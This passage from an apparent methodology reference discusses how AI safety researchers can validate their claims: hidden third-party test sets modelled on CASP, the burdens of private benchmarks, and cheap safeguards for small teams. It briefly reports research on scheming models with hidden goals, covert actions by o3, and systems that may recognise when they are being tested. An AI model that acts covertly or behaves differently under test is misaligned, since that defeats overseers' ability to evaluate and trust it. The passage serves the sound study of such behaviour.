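The most demanding safeguard is to have outsiders run the test. Structural biologists have done this since 1994 in CASP, a competition for programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Every two years, the organisers send teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. The teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured shapes. Because the answers aren't public, no team can tune its program to them. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of the other entrants in 2020, most biologists accepted the result, even though DeepMind had an interest in promoting its own program.

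A hidden test set controlled by people outside the team addresses most of the weaknesses discussed so far, because the team can't choose the set's design, adjust its labels, patch the method after it misses a case, or stop tuning when its score on the set happens to be high.

Safety researchers would find it hard to copy CASP's supply of answers. A protein's shape doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and laboratories keep measuring new shapes for their own reasons. Researchers have to build scheming models with known goals, as Anthropic did for its auditing game, because no other work produces them as a by-product. The builders' ideas about what a hidden goal looks like then become part of the test.

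A third party also creates problems. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the keeper of a private benchmark has sole control over access, updates and scoring, so everyone else has to trust the keeper's choices. If the keeper loses interest, the benchmark can go stale while people continue to cite it. They propose replacing some of the questions in every round, publishing the retired ones, and charging all entrants only for computing. They present this as an addition to open benchmarks and acknowledge that it needs a lot of work up front. NeurIPS gives authors little credit for private test sets, so the people doing that work would need some other reward.

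When a threat is new, there may be no institution to do any of this. The closest substitute is one researcher at another university who writes some test cases, keeps them private and runs the finished method on them once.

### What small teams and urgent threats can afford

One objection is that only large laboratories can provide all these safeguards. OpenAI could bring in Apollo, and Anthropic could assign four teams to one model, but two graduate students who have found a new threat can do neither. If reviewers demanded every safeguard, small teams would stop reporting new threats, and the field would learn about them later.

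The objection is right about the full list, but several of the most useful items take almost no effort. Publishing a fingerprint of the test file takes minutes, as does recording the first score before patching anything. Recording that score would have done more for AgentTrust's credibility than its second set of scenarios did. A team can also log the test designs it tried and report how many there were. Holding out a family of cases takes no extra work if the team decides to do it early enough. In He's study, one student registered the hypotheses and froze the benchmark.

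Getting cases from outsiders takes more work, but two small teams can trade. Each writes 200 cases for the other's threat without seeing the other's method. At 15 minutes a case, that is about 50 hours for each team. In the handover example, 200 new jobs would be just enough to be useful. If the checker again missed 8% and the instruction 15%, the checker's 7-point lead would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it would probably not be due to chance. If the lead shrank to 2 points, the team could not distinguish it from zero.

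Urgency is a good reason to release a safeguard before testing it thoroughly, but it rarely justifies an early claim that one safeguard is better than another. People being harmed need something that reduces the harm, and they lose little if the ranking comes six months later. The exception is an organisation that has to choose between two safeguards this week and can't run both. It should use whatever comparison it can get and plan to repeat it.

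A team that can't put a safeguard in place can therefore make a smaller claim. The table lists the minimum safeguards each claim seems to need. It is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. People could reasonably argue for more or less in any row.

| Claim | Least set of safeguards | How the cases above compare |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the problem is real and measurable | Dated cases and scoring rule; evidence of the behaviour that readers can check without using the method; some cases where the behaviour should be absent | The anti-scheming study supports it well, with covert actions in 13% of o3's tests before training |
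| Tractability: something reduces the problem | All the safeguards for existence; a frozen test, with the score recorded before any patch; at least one held-out family; an untreated system and a simple baseline; a check for side effects, including refusals; a realistic test if the system may recognise tests, or an adaptive one if somebody will try to defeat the method | The anti-scheming study supports it, with doubt about how much of the drop comes from recognising tests; AgentTrust lacks the score before patching |
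| Superiority: the authors' method is better than the alternatives | All the safeguards for tractability; rival methods tuned with similar effort; new cases from people with no stake in the result, or an outside test of the same behaviour; a hidden set with a third party if the lead is only a few points | None supports it in general; Anthropic's search baseline shows one task where the autoencoder is better and one where it isn't |
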